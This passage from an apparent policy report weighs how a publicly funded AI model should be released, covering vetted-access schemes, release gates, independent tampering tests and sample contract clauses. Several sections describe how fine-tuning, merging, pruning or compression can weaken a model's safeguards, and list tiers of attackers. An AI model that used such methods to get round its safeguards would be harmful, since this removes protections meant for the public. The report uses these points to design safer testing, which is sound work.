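Public release can follow tests, a delay or both. A delay lets the developer earn money from the model first and can also make the release safer. Tse and colleagues argue that acceptable risk depends partly on how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. A model too dangerous to publish in January might be acceptable in September, once software makers have fixed the flaws it can find.

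### How current schemes choose their users

The best-known scheme for vetted users is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up to give defenders a head start with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic began with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected less careful developers to have similar models soon, so it wanted partners to fix their software first.

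In June 2026 Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations. They come from more than 15 countries and include power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

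That is a sensible way to ration a model that finds software flaws, but a national funder could not copy it directly. A country of 20 million people may have no domestic software that affects 100 million. Its government would need a different criterion, such as the share of the population that depends on a system. Even a small firm like Pell would then have a strong claim if most of the country's hospitals used its product.

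Anthropic has kept the restriction for later models. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the earlier Mythos 5.1 as available only to a small set of vetted organisations. It has also offered one model in two tiers, as Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for partners. A funder could ask for the same arrangement, so that ordinary firms get a capable model with a filter that blocks its riskiest abilities. Because Anthropic hosts both tiers, it can cut off a partner that misuses the model, though the June suspension showed that a government can also make it cut off everyone.

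OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber reaches more people. Individual security workers can verify their identity, and companies can apply for their teams. The models then refuse less of their defensive work. OpenAI's restriction on GPT-5.6, by contrast, was temporary. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it was meant to allow time for tests and that the public got the model on 9 July.

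Developers of biological models have also combined different tiers of access. Google DeepMind offers AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules they bind to, as a free hosted service for non-commercial research. Academics can apply for the weights on similar terms. EvolutionaryScale published the weights of the smallest version of ESM3, a model that can design proteins, and offered the largest through a hosted service. Both companies had commercial reasons to restrict access, so these cases show that mixed access is practical but not that it prevents harm.

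### What a release gate has to settle

A release gate is a point at which test results determine whether a model moves to a wider tier of access. Z.AI used something similar for GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI gave more users hosted access, and after that it published the weights. Z.AI helped write the framework that presents this as an example to follow, but other developers could still copy the sequence.

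Casper and colleagues recommend such stages because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. They add that a developer offering fine-tuning at this stage would usually not want to restrict the training data, since it learns more by seeing what people try. But watching users reveals misuse only if some of the people who would misuse the weights use the model early. Vetted partners are unlikely to misuse it, and criminals who know that the weights are coming may wait for them. The developer therefore has to look for possible misuse itself, by tampering with the model before anyone else can.

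The tester should be independent of both the developer and the ministry, and a public safety institute is the obvious candidate. Where an institute has no channel for receiving models before release, as Money Today found in South Korea, a funding agreement could create one for subsidised models without a new law. The agreement would only have to require the developer to give the institute the weights before releasing them.

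The parties also need to agree on a threshold before training starts. The Centre for Future Generations complains that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In its 2025 example, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might give dangerous help with chemical and biological weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights were public, did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the weapons risk, so the comparison proves little about R1, but it is a reason for a funder to choose the tests itself and ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that links precise safety claims to evidence.

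Tse and colleagues think the threshold should be lower for public weights than for a hosted model, because a hosted model also has filters and account bans. For example, if a hosted model may score up to 60 on a test of dangerous ability, the limit for public weights might be 40. Larkfield could then offer customers a hosted model that scores 50 but could not publish its weights. Tse and colleagues would base the threshold on an overall judgement of who might misuse the model, where people would run it, what it can do and how well society could cope. This may suit a company deciding for itself, but a contract needs a more predictable standard, because Larkfield has to know what will count as a failure.

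For public release, the tester should score the tampered model, and it needs the same access to the weights as an attacker would have. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker:

- ordinary users with ready-made tools
- skilled developers with a single machine
- professional teams that can retrain the whole model
- groups with money, data and computing comparable to the developer's

A test that imitates only the first two would underestimate the danger to the public, because a professional team can publish its altered model for everyone else to use.

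Casper and colleagues warn that the results of tampering tests depend heavily on the attack's settings and that no standard procedure exists. Most tests use fine-tuning, although merging models, deleting some of the weights or compressing them can also weaken safeguards. The agreement should therefore set a minimum budget and a list of methods but let the tester choose the settings, so that Larkfield can't prepare for one particular attack. If Larkfield later changes Heron's training, tools or form of release, the tester should repeat the affected tests.

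### What happens after a failure

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model with documentation and basic safety practices. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, such as hosted access while testers assess whether to publish the weights. During hosted access, the host can still check users' identities and filter their requests. Developers suspend the release of a red-zone model until it has been re-evaluated. If testers move a published model into the red zone, nobody can recall the weights, so hosting platforms and the firms that use the model have to respond.

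A funded developer should not lose its subsidy if its model fails testing, because that threat would give it a strong reason to hide bad results. If the model fails, the sharing requirement should drop to a narrower tier of access. The funder should pay the final instalment when the developer delivers the model for testing, whatever the result.

But failing the gate should not be too profitable either. In the earlier example, Larkfield expects to earn 40 million euros more if it keeps Heron's weights private, so it would gain that much by failing. Larkfield might then put less effort into removing dangerous material from the training data, or even want the tester to find some. The funder can reduce this temptation by capping the price of hosted access, or by reclaiming part of the extra revenue while the weights stay closed.

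### The American plan for testing before release

The United States has a kind of access gate, but it is voluntary and apparently excludes open-weight models. President Trump signed the underlying order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

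Developers may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before its first limited release, which goes to other trusted partners that the government helps select. The order bars the use of these powers to require a licence for publishing models. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the review period was cut from 90 days, apparently because people in the White House and the industry feared it could lead to regulation.

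White House staff went through the resulting framework with large technology companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had yet to publish the framework, so there was still no official text to confirm the exemption (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

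The exemption made some sense if open models were well behind, as Dahlkamp and colleagues said. The case for it looks weaker now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. An American rule would not bind Moonshot, but American companies publish weights too. Open-weight models can also be tested before release, as the British and American institutes showed when they examined Kimi K3 a few days before its planned release. The institutes had no power to delay it, but a government that pays for a model can write that power into the funding agreement.

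### The gatekeeper's power

Tiered access gives someone the power to decide what each firm can access. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the American threshold and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. "Trusted partner" has no public criteria, so nobody can check whether a firm was rightly accepted or refused.

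Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict work for others, so they don't depend on the developers' money. Their government funding would matter, however, if the government had also paid for the model. The standards institute NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that an extra assessor takes time and money but thinks both are manageable.

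Testers can also face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A tester in that position might find it hard to fail a model that the president had praised.

Secret rules also favour companies that officials already know. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. Officials had shown it to selected companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

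A national scheme could easily end up the same way if Larkfield chose its own users, since it would have a reason to turn away competitors. The funder should publish the criteria for access, require a decision within perhaps 30 days and let refused firms appeal to someone outside both Larkfield and the ministry. This won't remove the gatekeeper's discretion, so an open release still has the advantage that Pell doesn't have to persuade anyone.

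### Confidential data, hosting bills and outside research

Hosted access also exposes firms' data. Larkfield can promise not to train on Pell's patient notes, but the logs it keeps to detect misuse may contain copies of them. Deleting the logs sooner protects patients but leaves investigators with less evidence. Encryption could in principle let a host process data it can't read, but Casper and colleagues report that existing methods can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, and Heron uses 40 billion for every token. For the most sensitive records, a contract to install one copy of the model on the hospital's premises is more realistic.

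Publishing the weights shifts the running costs to users, while someone must pay for hosted access every year. Ten machines of the kind described above would cost only about $7 million over five years, or 2 per cent of South Korea's reported budget for its national models. Staff would add to that, and a popular service might need hundreds of machines, though by then its users could pay for them. The greater danger is that a later government stops funding the service, which is another reason to have a second host ready.

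Outside researchers lose more than firms do, because some of their work requires the weights. A secured facility can admit researchers with a project and a supervisor, but it will probably exclude hobbyists like those who got Llama running on small devices. Publishing a smaller or less capable version of the model would give hobbyists something to work on.

Nor does keeping the weights on a host's machines guarantee safety, because hosted fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

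### Four models under the three approaches

The right condition depends on what the funded model can do. The table compares the three approaches for four kinds of model.

| Model | Publication | Domestic-only release | Tiered access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 30 billion weights | Cheap for firms to use, and normally adds little risk | Adds paperwork but little protection | Hosting that many firms could do without |
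| General model level with the open frontier | Adds little risk once, but repeated small advances add up | Denies foreigners little that they can't already get | Hosted use during tests, then usually publication |
| Model with cyber skills beyond any public one | Attackers and defenders get it on the same day | One leak is enough, and foreign software makers get no help | Defenders get it first |
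| Biological design model | Depends on what its training data left out | Nationality is a poor guide to who will use it safely | A public version, with the full one in a secured facility |

In the sample clauses below, the Tester is an outside body named in the agreement. The Limit, which the parties set before training, is the highest score that a tampered copy may reach on each listed test of dangerous ability.

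### A language model with 30 billion weights

If this model is compressed as tightly as gpt-oss-120b, it takes up about 16 gibibytes, so one data-centre chip can run it easily. A hospital could use it without a host, and Pell could install its own version there. Much better open models exist, so an attacker would normally gain nothing from this one, yet domestic-only release would still make Pell prove its eligibility to get it.

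A short test should be enough for a model this far behind the frontier. It should check whether the model was trained on unusual data or is much cheaper to run than others of similar ability, the two exceptions already discussed.

> The Developer shall publish the weights, documentation and test results within 60 days of completing training, under a licence that permits commercial use. It may withhold the weights only if the Tester finds that a tampered copy exceeds the Limit, or does better on a listed dangerous task than any public model at the same running cost.

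### A general model level with the open frontier

EUROPA might fall into this group if its developers succeed. Releasing its weights would probably add little risk, but the model could be slightly ahead on some dangerous task, and the testers would need time to find out. Firms can use the hosted version in the meantime.

A delay can also reduce the risk that a release adds. Suppose the model scores 32 on a dangerous task, the best public model scores 30, and public models improve by one point a month. Publishing the weights immediately would raise the best public score by two points. After two months, other public models would have reached 32 and the release would add nothing. This only works if other developers keep publishing. If they all waited for one another, the best public score would stay at 30 and the release would still add two points.

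Because models go out of date quickly, the delay should be short, and ninety days seems a reasonable compromise.

> Once training is complete, the Developer shall offer domestic firms hosted use and hosted fine-tuning on equal terms. It shall publish the weights after 90 days if the Tester finds that a tampered copy stays below the Limit and adds no more than the agreed margin to the abilities of public models. If the model fails either test, the Developer shall continue to offer hosted access at a capped price, and the Tester shall repeat the comparison every three months.

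### A model with cyber skills beyond any public one

Publishing this model would let attackers start searching for flaws on the same day as the people who have to fix them. Fixing a flaw usually takes longer than finding it, because someone has to write the repair, test it and persuade users to install it.

Sharing the weights only with domestic firms would risk a leak and also exclude people the country needs. The country's banks and hospitals run operating systems and browsers that foreign companies and volunteers maintain, and these maintainers are best placed to fix that software but wouldn't get the model. Project Glasswing accepts partners from many countries, which makes more sense for getting the software fixed.

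The restriction would probably give defenders only a few months' head start, judging by how soon an open model caught up with Mythos 5. A funder should therefore plan for defenders to use the model quickly and should review the restrictions often, because the restrictions mostly burden honest users once public models catch up. Until then, most domestic firms can manage with a version that filters out hacking requests.

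> The Developer shall keep the weights on its own secured systems. It shall offer the full model as a hosted service to domestic and foreign defenders who meet the Funder's published criteria, and a version with cyber filters to any domestic firm. Every three months, the Tester shall compare the model with the best public one and recommend whether to keep, relax or end these limits.

### A biological design model

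A biological design model may be small and poor at conversation, so general benchmarks are a weak measure of its danger. Its training data matters more, as the experiment with Evo 2 showed. A company that designs enzymes for detergents does not need a model trained on data about viruses that infect humans, so a public version trained without that data would serve most firms well.

Vaccine researchers may need the full version. Domestic-only release would give it to the detergent company and withhold it from a foreign laboratory working on the same outbreak. Approving named people for particular projects, as NIH does, is a better fit. The researchers could work in a secured facility and take their designs away after a check. Companies that screen synthetic DNA orders would provide a second check before anyone could make the designs.

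Testing the public version is itself hazardous. The Tester has to fine-tune it on data about dangerous viruses to find out how easily someone could restore the missing abilities. If the fine-tuning restores them, the Tester has created the kind of model that the gate is meant to keep out of circulation. The Tester should therefore do this work inside the facility and destroy the altered copy afterwards.

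> The Developer shall train a public version without data on viruses that infect humans. It shall publish that version's weights if the Tester, working in the secured facility within the agreed budget, cannot tamper with a copy so that it exceeds the Limit. Researchers with an approved project may use the full version in the facility but may not remove its weights or those of any derivative.
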